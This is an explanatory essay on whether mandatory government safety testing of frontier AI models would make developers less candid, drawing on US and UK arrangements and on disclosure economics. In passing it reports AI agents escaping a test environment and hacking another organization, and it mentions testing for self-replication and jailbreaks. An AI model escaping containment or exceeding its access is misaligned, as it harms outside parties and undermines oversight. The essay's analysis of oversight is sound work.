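# Whether mandatory AI safety testing would make developers less candid with government testers

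## The claim and how governments test AI models today

Government experts test advanced AI models for dangerous abilities, usually before the developers release them. The United States and Britain both run such tests, mostly under voluntary agreements with frontier developers (companies that build the most capable models). Some legislators want a testing mandate, a law that would require developers to submit their models for government testing.

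People oppose mandatory testing on grounds of cost, delay and competition with China. Some opponents accept that the testing is useful but argue that a mandate would make developers less candid. They say developers already tell government testers about worrying findings early and informally, and would stop doing so if cooperation became compulsory. Company lawyers would then give the authority only what the wording of the law requires, so the government would receive more paperwork but learn less.

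The objectors fear that mandatory testing would reduce candor, which means telling government testers early, fully and without being asked about findings that could hurt the developer. A company that hands over a model on request is cooperating, but that alone does not show candor, and neither does explaining a flaw after a newspaper has reported it.

### What testers can see for themselves

A government tester is a public body that examines AI models for dangerous abilities or behavior, whether or not it can enforce anything. The American and British testers are not regulators. The American one is a small unit of the Commerce Department. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and by October 2026 was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). CAISI is still the more familiar abbreviation.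 The British one is the AI Security Institute (AISI), which was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025.

Rob Reich, a Stanford political philosopher, worked at the American institute from April 2024 to January 2025. In his talk *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance*, Reich (2025) says the staff tested mainly for national security risks: help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and a model's ability to copy itself and keep running. A detailed agreement with each company set out how the staff would get access to the model and when the two sides would share information about the tests. Reich and his colleagues were careful to say that they were not certifying any model as safe.

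A developer can give such a tester four things. The first and most basic is access to the model, so that the tester can set it tasks and read its answers. This is called pre-deployment access when it happens before public release. The second is access to versions of the model with reduced safeguards. A finished model refuses many dangerous requests, and a tester who sees only refusals can judge how well the model refuses but not what it could do once someone gets around the refusals. The third is the results of the developer's own tests, which its staff run for months while the model is still in training. The fourth is informal warnings, such as an engineer mentioning that last week's version behaved strangely.

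A competent government tester can learn a great deal on its own if it has access to a model and to a version of that model with the refusals removed. It can even find things that the developer cannot. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, gives the example of checking whether a model knows classified information and might leak it, which is hard to do without a security clearance. But the tester depends on the developer to supply the version without refusals, and generally has to trust that the model it tests is the one the developer will release.

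Testers depend on developers' candor much more for internal results and warnings than for access to models, because even full access to a finished model does not reveal what happened on the company's own computers during training. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that a group of its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked into another organization's system. A tester examining the final product could not have discovered this. The same is true of near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but did not, because they leave no victim to complain and usually only employees know about them.

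### The American arrangements

On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced that it had early access to models from Google, Microsoft and xAI. It already had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. A few days later, the announcement disappeared from its website. CNN's Hadas Gold reported in *'It feels like early COVID'* that the White House had asked for the deletion because the announcement would conflict with an order President Trump planned to sign.

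Reich took no part in the original negotiations over such agreements but thinks they were easy because the companies benefit from signing. They can say that they are not the ones judging their own models, and if something terrible happens later, an official test on the record may help them in court. These benefits explain why companies give testers access, but they don't explain candor well, since a company can get both without volunteering any damaging facts.

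President Trump's June 2 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for testing AI models. A developer can ask whether its model is a "covered frontier model," a label that the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) assigns based on classified tests of hacking ability. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, under terms that protect confidentiality and intellectual property. Under Section 3(c), nothing in the section authorizes mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits.

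The framework covers access to models but gives developers no channel for reporting what their own staff have found. The order calls for confidentiality terms, but its last section gives no one an enforceable right under it, so a developer worried about what officials might do with its information has to rely on a contract or another law for protection.

Officials finished the framework on time, Stanciuc (2026) reported on August 4 in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*. It tests only cybersecurity, not biology or the other subjects CAISI had worked on. According to Hadas Gold, people inside the companies remained unsure which models the review would cover.

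In late September, Trump signed an accord with SpaceX (which owns xAI), Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. Microsoft, which has an agreement with CAISI, did not sign. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines the six companies accepted in December. By December 31, 2026, each company is to set up an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and publish a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum standards in place and aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing. The dated commitments do not include a promise to tell government testers what the safety team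 or the auditor finds.

The officials who run the accord have nonetheless made clear that they expect companies to report problems. They lead a White House task force called the Super Intelligence Force. It adopted its charter on October 15, which started a 120-day period for working out how the government should handle AI, according to Ashley Gold (2026) in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*. One of its vice chairs, the defense official Emil Michael, is to build a system through which companies warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that make a model ignore its safeguards). Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the leaders told the companies that same week that "delayed notification" would "not be tolerated." The task force discussed no new laws or rules at its meeting, so it is unclear what would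 happen to a company that notified late. American testing is therefore voluntary, but it is no longer just an informal exchange between scientists.

CAISI is also closer to political power than it was. On October 12, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by the news site The Information that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House and answer to two of Trump's advisers. A month later, an Associated Press story, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), cited two former officials who said the White House had asked CAISI staff to report to it informally. By then the center had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research. Its budget was $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's. Critics quoted in the story fear politicians will soften findings to please the industry. Others think closeness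 to the president could bring the center money and influence.

Developers' candor with CAISI depends mainly on who else hears what they say. CAISI's parent, the Commerce Department, used export controls in 2026 to force Anthropic to withdraw two models. CAISI has no such powers itself, but an engineer with bad news about a model might reasonably wonder whether it is safe to tell an agency inside a department that does.

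### The British arrangements

AISI also tests models by agreement with developers. In 2024 it tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and shared the results with its American counterpart under a memorandum between the two institutes. Depending on the terms, then, information a developer gives to one institute may also reach the other. Britain has no general requirement that AI models be approved before release. Its regulators mostly check afterwards whether a company has broken existing law.

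Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, defended this arrangement in February 2026, when the Labour MP Chi Onwurah asked whether he planned to put AISI on a statutory footing. According to the transcript of the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026), he said AISI is "unparalleled globally in its access to models pre-deployment" and that he had seen no reason to think changing its design would improve that access. He promised to keep the question under review. He also told the committee that AISI helps developers reduce risks before release, while regulators enforce the law afterwards.

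Narayan's argument about access is sensible, but it doesn't address candor. AISI could have the best access in the world and still learn of a near miss after everyone else, and Narayan did not claim otherwise. He also compares AISI only with other governments' testers, most of which also work by agreement or have only just begun, so the comparison doesn't show how much access AISI would get if the law required testing.

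### The candor claim at full strength

The best argument for keeping testing voluntary is roughly as follows. The people who build a new model have the most valuable information about it, and much of that information is ambiguous, such as an odd result in a half-trained model or a safeguard that failed once and then worked again. No law can list such things in advance. Developers risk little by sharing them with government testers who cannot punish anyone, and they can benefit, because the testers have expertise and secrets of their own to offer in return. If the testers gain legal powers, anything a developer tells them could become evidence. Someone in the company then has to ask whether the law requires the disclosure, and for ambiguous findings the answer is usually no. Testers would therefore be sure to get the clear-cut reports, many of which they would have received anyway, but they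 would lose the early hints.

Pistillo and Stix (2024) make the argument briefly in *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing*. Both are researchers at Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI models for deception. They write that fear of legal liability impedes sharing and that the testers' lack of regulatory powers "enables unfiltered information sharing." They reason from incentives and cite no case of a developer being more candid because the tester lacked such powers.

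They do not oppose regulation, either, and they complain that developers share too little, too late. Their survey of laws and company policies as of late 2024 found that few specified what developers should disclose or when, and that none of the voluntary codes required disclosure before release. Anthropic had promised to notify a US government body if a model needed stronger protections than its standard ones, but had not said when. OpenAI had made no comparable promise. The paper that states the candor claim most plainly is therefore also evidence against the claim's premise that developers are already candid, though written policies are an imperfect guide to what people say informally.

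Pistillo and Stix also consider testers with enforcement powers, such as the EU's AI Office, and do not rule out information sharing there. They propose a firewall that would bar the unit receiving the information from passing it to colleagues who enforce the rules. Alternatively, the law could shield companies from liability for what they report in good faith, or reward them for coming forward, as European cartel law does by exempting the first cartel member to confess from any fine. These are all forms of protected disclosure, meaning information given under a rule that limits its use against the giver. If these protections work, then developers stay silent because of how officials can use the information, and a legal duty to provide it need not make them less candid.

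The best-placed witness for the claim, Richard Horne, comes from outside AI. He heads Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), and in July 2025 the chair of a parliamentary committee asked him which powers he wished he had. Horne replied that having no powers is "really important" (Business and Trade Sub-Committee, *UK economic security*, 2025, transcript reproduced by Beyond the Vote). The chief executive of a telecoms company had told him that with a regulator, "I would have two lawyers with me," and the conversation would not be collaborative. Horne thinks organizations share information with the NCSC because it is not a regulator.

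Horne has dealt with companies for years, and the chief executive described exactly the mechanism the candor claim needs. But this is one executive's remark, retold by the head of an agency whose standing depends on it, and it concerns hacking, where the company is a victim that wants help. A developer whose own model has misbehaved is closer to being the culprit.

In the same session, Horne also credited the financial regulator with a "step change" in the security of the big banks over the previous decade. British companies that talk freely to the NCSC are often also overseen by a regulator with powers that the NCSC lacks. His evidence supports separating the agency that companies confide in from the one that enforces rules, but it gives little reason to think that the first works better when the second doesn't exist.

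### The case that silence is the default

Supporters of mandatory testing doubt that companies will volunteer the findings that matter most. If a company has a near miss that nobody outside knows about, reporting it brings questions and might lead to a delay or a leak, while keeping quiet has no consequences unless an employee talks. The company can give testers broad access and share routine test results but still withhold this one finding, and its openness about the rest will make the omission harder to notice. On this view, developers tend to volunteer only the findings that do them little harm.

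James Babbage of the National Crime Agency, who sat beside Horne at the hearing, had no complaint about the companies that the committee had heard from that day. But he wanted it to become normal for hacked companies to tell the police very quickly, because investigators lose evidence while they wait. The warning from the Super Intelligence Force also suggests that officials can't count on prompt notification. If they could, officials who oppose new rules would hardly threaten companies over late notification.

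None of this proves that a law would do better. A company willing to hide a near miss from a friendly tester may also hide it from a regulator, and more carefully.

### Splitting the claim

"Mandates would destroy candor" is three claims in one, and each could be true or false without the others:

- Developers are candid with government testers now.
- A legal duty would make them less so.
- The loss would outweigh what the duty brings in.

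A little arithmetic shows how they fit together. Suppose that developers now volunteer a share *v* of their serious findings. A new duty covers a share *d* of such findings, and developers report a share *c* of those it covers. Of the findings outside the duty, they go on volunteering a share *w*. The tester then hears about

*dc* + (1 − *d*)*w*

of all serious findings, where before it heard about *v*. The duty does harm if the new figure is lower.

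In a hypothetical case chosen to be unfavorable to the duty, it covers only half of serious findings, developers report 90% of those, and they voluntarily share only 10% of the rest. The tester then learns of 50% of serious findings, 45% through the duty and 5% voluntarily. That is fewer than before if developers had been volunteering 80%, but two and a half times as many if they had been volunteering 20%, even though voluntary sharing fell sharply.

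Even if mandatory testing makes developers less candid, as it may well do, the mandate could still be worth having. That depends heavily on *v*, how candid developers are today, which defenders of the voluntary system more often assume than argue for. The formula does favor the mandate in one respect, because it counts all findings equally. If the hints that no law can define are also the ones that prevent disasters, losing them does more harm than their share of the findings suggests.

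### Access, reports and permission

"Mandatory testing" can also mean quite different demands on a company, and they should not affect candor equally.

A duty to give access requires the developer to let the tester use the model, but the developer can comply without telling the tester anything about it. Because the tester can examine the model even if the company is unwilling, candor becomes less necessary and perhaps less common. Unless the law specifies what the tester should receive, the developer may leave the model's safeguards on and answer no questions.

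A reporting duty is a legal obligation to tell an authority about defined events or findings. Under the EU's AI Act, for example, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has "high impact capabilities." Such a duty affects candor directly by making it illegal to withhold some information. But it also makes it easier for developers and their lawyers to leave out whatever falls just outside the legal definition of what must be reported.

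Under a permission requirement, a developer cannot release a model until an official consents. American nuclear plants are subject to such a requirement, but under section 3(c) of Trump's order, nothing in his testing framework authorizes one for AI models. The candor claim is most plausible under this kind of rule, because a worrying remark to officials can stop a launch, which gives the developer a reason to withhold the findings that would justify a delay.

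A legislature can choose among these powers. It could require access and leave reporting voluntary, or require reports to a body that has no say over releases. Evidence that licensing makes companies guarded is therefore weak evidence against a law that only requires companies to give testers access. The argument about two lawyers is about regulators in general, and people on both sides of the debate apply it too broadly or dismiss it without saying which of these powers they mean.

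### How one would measure candor

Speed is the easiest measure of candor to use. It is the number of days between a company discovering a problem and telling the tester. Public documents give a rough idea of the scale. OpenAI released GPT-4o on May 13, 2024, and published its system card, which describes the model's risks and tests, 87 days later, on August 8. That was the delay in telling the public, and OpenAI may have briefed officials much sooner.

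Completeness is the share of what the company knew that it passed on. Calculating it requires finding out what the company knew, which usually takes an investigation, a lawsuit or a whistleblower. The share of disclosures that were unprompted comes closest to the definition of candor, because it distinguishes companies that volunteer information from those that give it only when asked. Calculating that share requires a record of who raised each matter first. A tester could keep such a record fairly easily, but CAISI now publishes nothing, and outsiders have no other way to see it.

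Counting reports would not show whether developers have become more candid, because a rise and a fall in the number are equally hard to interpret. A rise could mean that developers are more candid, that their models are more dangerous, or that companies are reporting defensively, filing many uninformative reports so that nobody can punish them for leaving one out.

Most of the measurable evidence therefore comes from public failures that someone later investigated to establish who knew what and when. This sample overrepresents failures because it omits cases where a developer told CAISI about a problem and fixed it within days.

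## What theory predicts when disclosure becomes compulsory

Public failures make up most of the record, so it helps to work out first how a developer acting only in its own interest would behave. Simple algebra explains much of this behavior, and the results partly support each side of the debate.

Suppose a developer's staff find something worrying in a model, and the company has to decide whether to tell the government tester. Telling brings a benefit *b*, such as technical help and goodwill. It also brings a loss *L*, which is whatever the developer suffers once the government knows, such as awkward questions, extra work and perhaps a late launch. If the company says nothing, the government finds out anyway with probability *p*, and the company then suffers *L* plus a penalty *F* for concealment.

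A developer that tells gets *b* − *L*. One that conceals can expect −*p*(*L* + *F*). So it tells when

*b* − *L* ≥ −*p*(*L* + *F*),

which rearranges to

*b* + *pF* ≥ (1 − *p*)*L*.

The left side is the benefit of disclosing and the penalty the company can expect to avoid by doing so. The right side is what it can expect to save by staying quiet, since it suffers *L* for certain if it discloses but only with probability *p* if it doesn't.

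The following example compares voluntary testing with a testing mandate that includes a reporting duty. The numbers are illustrative. Nobody has measured these quantities for an AI developer, and other numbers would give different results.

| Finding and rules | *b* | *p* | *F* | *L* | *b* + *pF* | (1 − *p*)*L* | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grave, voluntary terms | 20 | 0.1 | 0 | 100 | 20 | 90 | conceals |
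| Grave, under the mandate | 5 | 0.2 | 500 | 100 | 105 | 80 | tells |
| Minor, voluntary terms | 20 | 0.1 | 0 | 20 | 20 | 18 | tells |
| Minor, outside the legal definition | 5 | 0.2 | 0 | 20 | 5 | 16 | conceals |

Under a mandate, the government learns of the grave finding but no longer learns of the minor one. "Minor" here means only that the company would suffer little harm if the government knew. The finding may still be one of the early hints that opponents of mandates worry about losing.

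In the minor case, the developer stops telling only because *b* falls from 20 to 5. The mandate also doubles the chance of discovery, which by itself makes telling more attractive, and if *b* had fallen only to 16, the developer would still have told. Anyone who claims that a mandate reduces candor therefore has to explain why compulsion would destroy goodwill or make the government's knowledge more damaging to the developer. Review by lawyers is one plausible reason, and another is that officials give a company no credit for doing what they think it owes them, but the model assumes that *b* falls and doesn't prove it.

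The grave case depends just as heavily on the chance of discovery. If the mandate had left *p* at 0.1, the comparison would be 55 for concealment against 90 for disclosure, and the developer would conceal the finding despite a penalty of 500. The penalty would have to reach 850 before the developer would disclose. A reporting duty that nobody can check therefore does little to encourage disclosure, even when the penalty is large.

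### Blocking releases and protecting those who tell

Suppose the authority can also block a release. Disclosing a serious finding may now prevent the developer's launch, so let *L* rise from 100 to 150. The right side of the inequality becomes 120, the left side stays at 105, and the developer conceals the finding again. The legislature could restore disclosure by raising the penalty from 500 to 575. Each extra unit of *L* requires (1 − *p*)/*p* extra units of penalty, which is 4 when the chance of discovery is 0.2 but 99 when it is 0.01. When the launch is valuable and the finding is well hidden, the necessary penalty soon exceeds anything a court would impose.

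This probably understates the problem, because a power to block launches mainly hurts developers that disclose before the launch. A developer that officials catch a year later has already earned a year's revenue. If the extra 50 falls only on developers that disclose, the penalty has to rise to 625.

Protecting disclosure can make a developer more candid. Suppose a rule reduces the loss to a developer that comes forward but not to one that officials catch. Under the mandate, the developer discloses the minor finding once its loss from doing so falls from 20 to 9. Under voluntary terms, it discloses the grave finding once that loss falls from 100 to 30, even without a mandate or penalty.

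It is unclear whether a government could reduce a developer's risk from disclosure that far. It can promise not to fine the company, leak the finding or pass it to prosecutors, and a firewall like the one Pistillo and Stix propose would make that promise easier to believe. But it can hardly promise to ignore a finding that a model helps people make biological weapons.

### How cheap confession has to be

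In *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, the Harvard economists Kaplow and Shavell (1994) worked out the general rule for rewarding people who report themselves. In their model, an authority examines people at random and fines those who have done something harmful. Anyone who reports the act beforehand pays a smaller but certain amount instead. People report if this amount is no more than the fine multiplied by the chance of getting caught. With a fine of 1,000 and a one-in-ten chance of getting caught, they report if they would pay 100 or less.

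In the model, such leniency doesn't encourage bad behavior, because someone who expects to pay 100 on average for a harmful act is no more willing to commit it when the penalty is exactly 100. The authority deters as many people as before and saves the expense of examining those who confess. When Kaplow and Shavell allow for offenses that vary in seriousness, the authority's best policy is one in which it examines people most often when they report nothing.

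The less likely discovery is, the larger the discount has to be. A near miss with one chance in a hundred of being discovered would justify waiving 99% of the penalty. Kaplow and Shavell think real discounts are often much too small, and give this as one reason many people don't report themselves. Other people underestimate the risk, don't realize they have broken a rule, or know that their case is especially hard to detect.

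Their argument supports protected disclosure but not testing without penalties, because the offer of a reduced penalty attracts developers only if there is a penalty to reduce. Where there is no fine and discovery is unlikely, disclosing a problem must not hurt developers and may even have to benefit them, so their candor depends entirely on the help and goodwill the tester can offer.

The theory also fits AI imperfectly because it assumes that the authority sets the whole penalty for confessing. A developer that admits to a serious flaw may lose customers and months of work regardless of the law. Kaplow and Shavell also accept that, because processing reports costs money, the least harmful acts may not be worth reporting. That is a reason to keep a reporting duty narrow, which matters for the minor finding in the table.

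### What outsiders can infer from silence

If outsiders are suspicious enough, penalties may be unnecessary. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, gives the example of a seller with a closed box that holds between zero and 100 apples. The seller can stay silent but cannot lie. If he says nothing, buyers should conclude that the box is empty, because with three apples in it he would have said "at least three." If he says "at least six," they should conclude that it holds exactly six, because with seven he would have said seven. Every seller with more than the minimum wants to distinguish himself from those with less, so everyone ends up telling the whole truth, a result economists call unraveling.

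Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) reaches the same result for what he calls games of persuasion. He gives the example of a regulated firm trying to influence its regulator. If the regulator can tell that the firm is withholding something, it assumes the worst, so the firm does best to disclose everything. On this reasoning, a government tester could get full disclosure from developers without any law, by treating every gap in their reports as bad news.

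Unraveling works only if the developer cares what the tester believes. A buyer who suspects that a box is empty won't pay for it, but a tester with no say over a model's release can do little about its suspicions. A purely voluntary system therefore lacks some of the pressure that unraveling requires.

Testers are also short of time. A tester with 30 days and a small staff is in much the same position as the buyer in Milgrom's model, who can take in only a few of the facts that the salesman knows. Milgrom finds that the salesman then reports the most favorable ones. The buyer correctly assumes that the rest are worse, but he never learns how much worse.

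The weakest assumption, though, is that outsiders know what the company knows. In Grossman's example, buyers know that the seller has counted the apples. Dye (2017), in *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure*, explains that when buyers can't tell whether a seller has information, sellers with bad news can hide among those who are silent because they have nothing to report and can't prove it.

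A simple example shows how much companies can hide. Suppose 100 companies each have a product whose danger is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. Half have never tested it. The other half know the figure and report it only if it is lower than what outsiders would assume from silence. The cutoff settles at about 59, so companies report results below that and hide the rest. The silent group then consists of 50 companies that never tested, with an average danger of 50, and about 21 that are hiding results averaging 79. The average for the whole group is 59, so outsiders assume that figure for any silent company, including one hiding a result of 90.

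The informed companies hide roughly the worst two-fifths of their results. Even a little doubt about which companies have looked lets them hide their most dangerous findings. If only ten companies in 100 had never looked, the informed ones would still hide about the worst quarter, and if only one in 100 had never looked, they would hide the worst 9%.

For AI, this suggests that a developer's silence should be more suspicious when testers have reason to expect that results exist. If a developer has publicly committed to testing every model for help with biological weapons, and the results are missing, the tester has good reason to be suspicious. But no one outside the company knows whether its engineers looked through last month's training logs for signs of an agent trying to escape. A tester could reduce this uncertainty by asking which tests the developer ran, as well as what they found.

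Adding a reporting duty changes who stays silent. *Enforcement and disclosure* (Franke and Simons, 2023) models a law that obliges firms to disclose if their value is below some threshold, with an authority that catches some of those that don't. The worst firms comply, but those closer to the threshold stay silent because they are less likely to be caught and would pay less if they were. Even with detection as strong as the model allows and damages equal to what investors overpaid, only the worse half of the firms required to disclose do so. More frequent detection is more effective than larger penalties at improving compliance.

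Stricter enforcement also reduces voluntary disclosure in this model. It forces the worst firms to disclose, so silence looks less suspicious and fewer good firms disclose voluntarily. The net result is that fewer firms disclose overall. This is about as close as formal theory comes to the candor claim, but the lost disclosures are good news, which a tester looking for danger needs less. Investors' estimates also become more accurate on average.

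According to Dye, higher damages can make sellers disclose less often, because the damages go to the buyer. A buyer who expects compensation if the seller turns out to have hidden a defect will pay more for something sold without disclosure, and the higher price rewards the seller for staying silent. A fine paid to the government would not have this effect. The working version of the article, Dye (2015), also assumes that the expected damages are smaller than the seller's gain from hiding the defect. If they were larger, sellers with bad news would prefer to disclose it.

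### Choosing not to look

A developer can also avoid a reporting duty by never learning anything it would have to report. This strategic ignorance is a more serious objection to mandates than the loss of informal hints, because a company cannot report or fix a problem it never finds.

Polinsky and Shavell's *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (2010) analyzes mandatory disclosure with a model in which each firm decides whether to pay for research into the dangers of its product. A bad result hurts sales if the firm has to disclose it. Research is worth more to firms when disclosure is voluntary, because they can publish good results and withhold bad ones, so more firms do it. Society may be better or worse off under voluntary disclosure as a result, and Polinsky and Shavell could find no simple condition that separates the two cases.

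Supporters of voluntary testing should be careful with this result, because in the model firms never volunteer bad news. The extra research helps because consumers hear more good news and buy safe products they would otherwise have avoided. A tester that wants to hear about dangers learns of none under voluntary disclosure, but under mandatory disclosure it learns of every danger found by the firms that still look for them.

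But the model also assumes that firms can't make a product safer after discovering a danger, while an AI developer can retrain a system or add safeguards. Extra testing may then prevent harm even if the company tells no one what it found, which favors keeping disclosure voluntary.

The earlier numbers show roughly how much a developer gains by not looking. Under the mandate, a developer that finds and reports a grave problem ends up with 5 − 100, or −95. If it never looks, there is still a 0.2 chance that someone else discovers the problem, in which case it loses 100, but it faces no penalty for concealment because it had nothing to conceal. Its expected loss is 20. Ignorance therefore reduces its loss by 75 for each such problem, and it will look only if knowing is worth more than that, for example because it can fix the flaw before customers notice. Under the voluntary terms, the developer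 loses 10 whether it looks and keeps quiet or doesn't look at all, so it has no such reason to stay ignorant.

A legislature can remove the temptation not to look by penalizing ignorance too. If the company owes the same 500 for a grave problem it should have looked for but didn't, not looking costs it 120 on average, so it does better to look and report. The law must then state in advance what a developer should look for, which is much easier for known dangers than for new ones.

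There is some experimental support for the psychology. *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* reviews it briefly.

This 2026 paper describes variants of the dictator game, in which one person decides how to split money with another. Dana and colleagues found in 2007 that players use uncertainty about the consequences to excuse selfish choices while still appearing fair. But these players were individuals in a laboratory, whereas a company that avoids an obvious test risks its employees noticing and saying so.

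Schweizer (2017), in *Incentives to Acquire Information under Mandatory versus Voluntary Disclosure*, studies two parties negotiating a contract and finds that under voluntary disclosure, a party with all the bargaining power often spends more on information than it is worth to society. This seems a minor worry for AI safety, where few people argue that developers test too much for dangers.

### When the government runs the tests

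The argument about strategic ignorance assumes that the company decides what to test. Polinsky and Shavell say that if the government could perfectly control how firms investigate their products, it should require them to disclose the results, because requiring disclosure could not then discourage research. They set this possibility aside because regulators know too little to have such control. American rules, for example, required manufacturers to test bicycle brakes with a 150-pound rider but not a heavier one, and to test whether mattresses resist fire but not whether the smoke is toxic.

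A testing mandate goes further than those rules because officials run the tests themselves. When they test competently for an ability, the chance of discovery approaches certainty. At *p* = 1 the right side of the inequality is zero, so the developer gains nothing by staying silent about the ability or by not testing for it. It may even test more, to find problems before the government does.

The old incentives remain for dangers outside the tester's list and for anything that happened during training, so a developer that fears a reporting duty can still avoid looking for them. Some developers might also spend less on their own tests and leave the known dangers to the government, which would be a loss if their engineers are better at finding them. Government testing therefore largely answers Polinsky and Shavell's objection where officials know what to look for, but not for unexpected dangers,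 where the tester still needs the developer to be candid.

### Whether compulsion destroys goodwill

The argument so far treats *b* as fixed, but the candor claim is largely about how it changes. *Going by the Book* (1982), by the political scientists Eugene Bardach and Robert Kagan, is the classic account of how regulators lose goodwill. It describes American inspectors who enforced rules legalistically, citing all deviations, even those that endangered no one. Managers who had thought of themselves as responsible came to see the inspectors as unreasonable. They stopped volunteering information, did only what the rules literally required and fought citations they would once have accepted. Companies also learned from one another how to resist.

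This describes minimal compliance well and gives a reason for the fall in *b*, which is only an assumption in the table. But Bardach and Kagan objected to a style of enforcement. They did not want to abolish inspectors' powers and thought a good inspector gets cooperation by using judgment about which violations matter.

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), the lawyer and economist Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite agreed that punishing everyone drives away companies that would have cooperated out of a sense of responsibility, but argued that relying on persuasion alone lets other companies take advantage. They proposed that regulators start with persuasion and move up step by step, through warnings and fines to the suspension or loss of a license, only when a company fails to cooperate. When the company cooperates again, the regulator returns to persuasion. They pictured the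 steps as a pyramid because most cases should end at the bottom. They thought a regulator could start with persuasion because both sides know it can impose harsher penalties.

In the terms of the model, Bardach and Kagan warn that applying *F* mechanically lowers *b*, while Ayres and Braithwaite hold that a large *F* kept in reserve need not lower it much. The candor claim differs from Ayres and Braithwaite's theory in holding that a penalty spoils the relationship merely by existing, which experimenters can test in a laboratory. Horne's story about the two lawyers suggests that the candor claim is right, since the executive would apparently bring them no matter how the regulator behaved.

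Frontier AI suits the step-by-step approach in one way, because the few developers deal repeatedly with the same officials and each side can remember how the other behaved. But the approach also needs officials who can tell when a company has stopped cooperating, which again depends on the chance of discovery. And it needs intermediate steps. The American government has so far had little between a polite request and the export controls it used against Anthropic. If a company reports a near miss three weeks late, a request is too weak a response and a forced withdrawal is far too severe.

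## Experiments on control and statistics on self-reported violations

Laboratory experiments can show whether merely imposing a requirement makes people less generous. *The Hidden Costs of Control* (Falk and Kosfeld, 2006) reports the best-known one, which pairs an "agent" with a "principal." The agent starts with 120 units of experimental money and decides how many to transfer to the principal, who receives two units for each one the agent gives up. Before the agent decides, the principal chooses whether to impose a minimum transfer.

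Most agents gave less when the principal imposed a minimum, and most of those who reacted badly said they took it as a sign of distrust. The usual economic view, by contrast, is that a minimum can only help the principal, because a purely selfish agent gives nothing when free to choose and exactly the minimum otherwise.

A minimum therefore has two opposite effects, and which is larger depends on how high the minimum is. Suppose that, of ten agents, seven would freely give 30 units each and three would give nothing, for a total of 210. If the principal imposes a minimum of 10, the three selfish agents give 10 each, but if the other seven take offense and cut their gifts to 20, the total falls to 170. If the minimum is 20 and the seven still give 20, the total is 200. With a minimum of 30, all ten give 30 and the total is 300. Falk and Kosfeld found a similarly uneven pattern, in which principals'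 earnings did not steadily rise or fall as control tightened.

In the AI case, the minimum is a reporting duty, and candor is whatever the developer shares beyond it. The example suggests that a weak duty may be worse than none, while a demanding one can make up for the lost goodwill. But a legislature can set a high minimum only for things it can define, which leaves out the early hints.

### Smaller effects in later experiments

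Researchers at the Max Planck Institute of Economics in Jena repeated the experiment several times, and their conclusion changed. Ploner and Ziegelmeyer (2007), in *The Hidden Costs of Control*, called their first attempt an unsuccessful replication. After three repetitions with 364 subjects, Ploner, Schmelz and Ziegelmeyer (2010), in *Hidden Costs of Control*, wrote that their results "largely conflict" with the original. After a fourth repetition, with 476 subjects in all, Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner (2011), in *Hidden costs of control*, largely confirmed that the hidden costs exist but found them usually too small to significantly undermine the benefits of control. The change is partly in emphasis, since the 2010 version had also found hidden costs that were mostly small. FORRT's *The Hidden Costs of Control*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, records the outcome as mixed.

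In the imaginary group above, a minimum of 10 raises total giving as long as the seven generous agents each cut their gifts by no more than about 4 units. The later experiments suggest that real cuts are often around that size or smaller. This counts against the strong form of the candor claim, that compulsion reduces cooperation overall.

At the end of each session, the Jena researchers also gave their subjects the questionnaire that Falk and Kosfeld had used, which asks how motivated people would feel in imagined workplaces. The answers did resemble the original ones. People said that control would put them off, but it put them off much less when they played for money. To find out why, Ziegelmeyer and colleagues ran the game with another 228 subjects and paid everyone a flat fee, so that decisions didn't affect anyone's earnings. The hidden costs of control now significantly outweighed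 the benefits.

This is a reason to be cautious about testimony from companies. The telecoms executive who told Horne that he would bring two lawyers to a regulator was predicting his own reaction, and people seem to overstate their resentment when nothing is at stake. He may still have been right, since he had presumably met regulators before. But a survey asking AI developers whether a mandate would make them less open would probably exaggerate the effect, even if they all answered honestly.

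The experiment differs from a testing mandate in ways that could make the real effect smaller or larger. A principal who imposes a minimum has chosen to distrust a particular agent, whereas a law applies to every frontier developer, including those that legislators trust. The economist Bruno Frey has argued that control backfires less in distant relationships than in close ones, which would make a statute less damaging than control by a boss. On the other hand, students lose only a few coins by being generous, and they have no legal department that would limit their generosity whether or not they felt insulted.

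### Power and trust in tax research

In these games, imposing a requirement also signals distrust, so the effect of the requirement is hard to separate from the effect of the distrust. Tax researchers have tried to vary the two independently. The psychologists Erich Kirchler, Erik Hoelzl and Ingrid Wahl proposed in 2008 that people who trust the tax authority pay willingly, while people who think it is powerful pay because they expect it to catch them if they don't.

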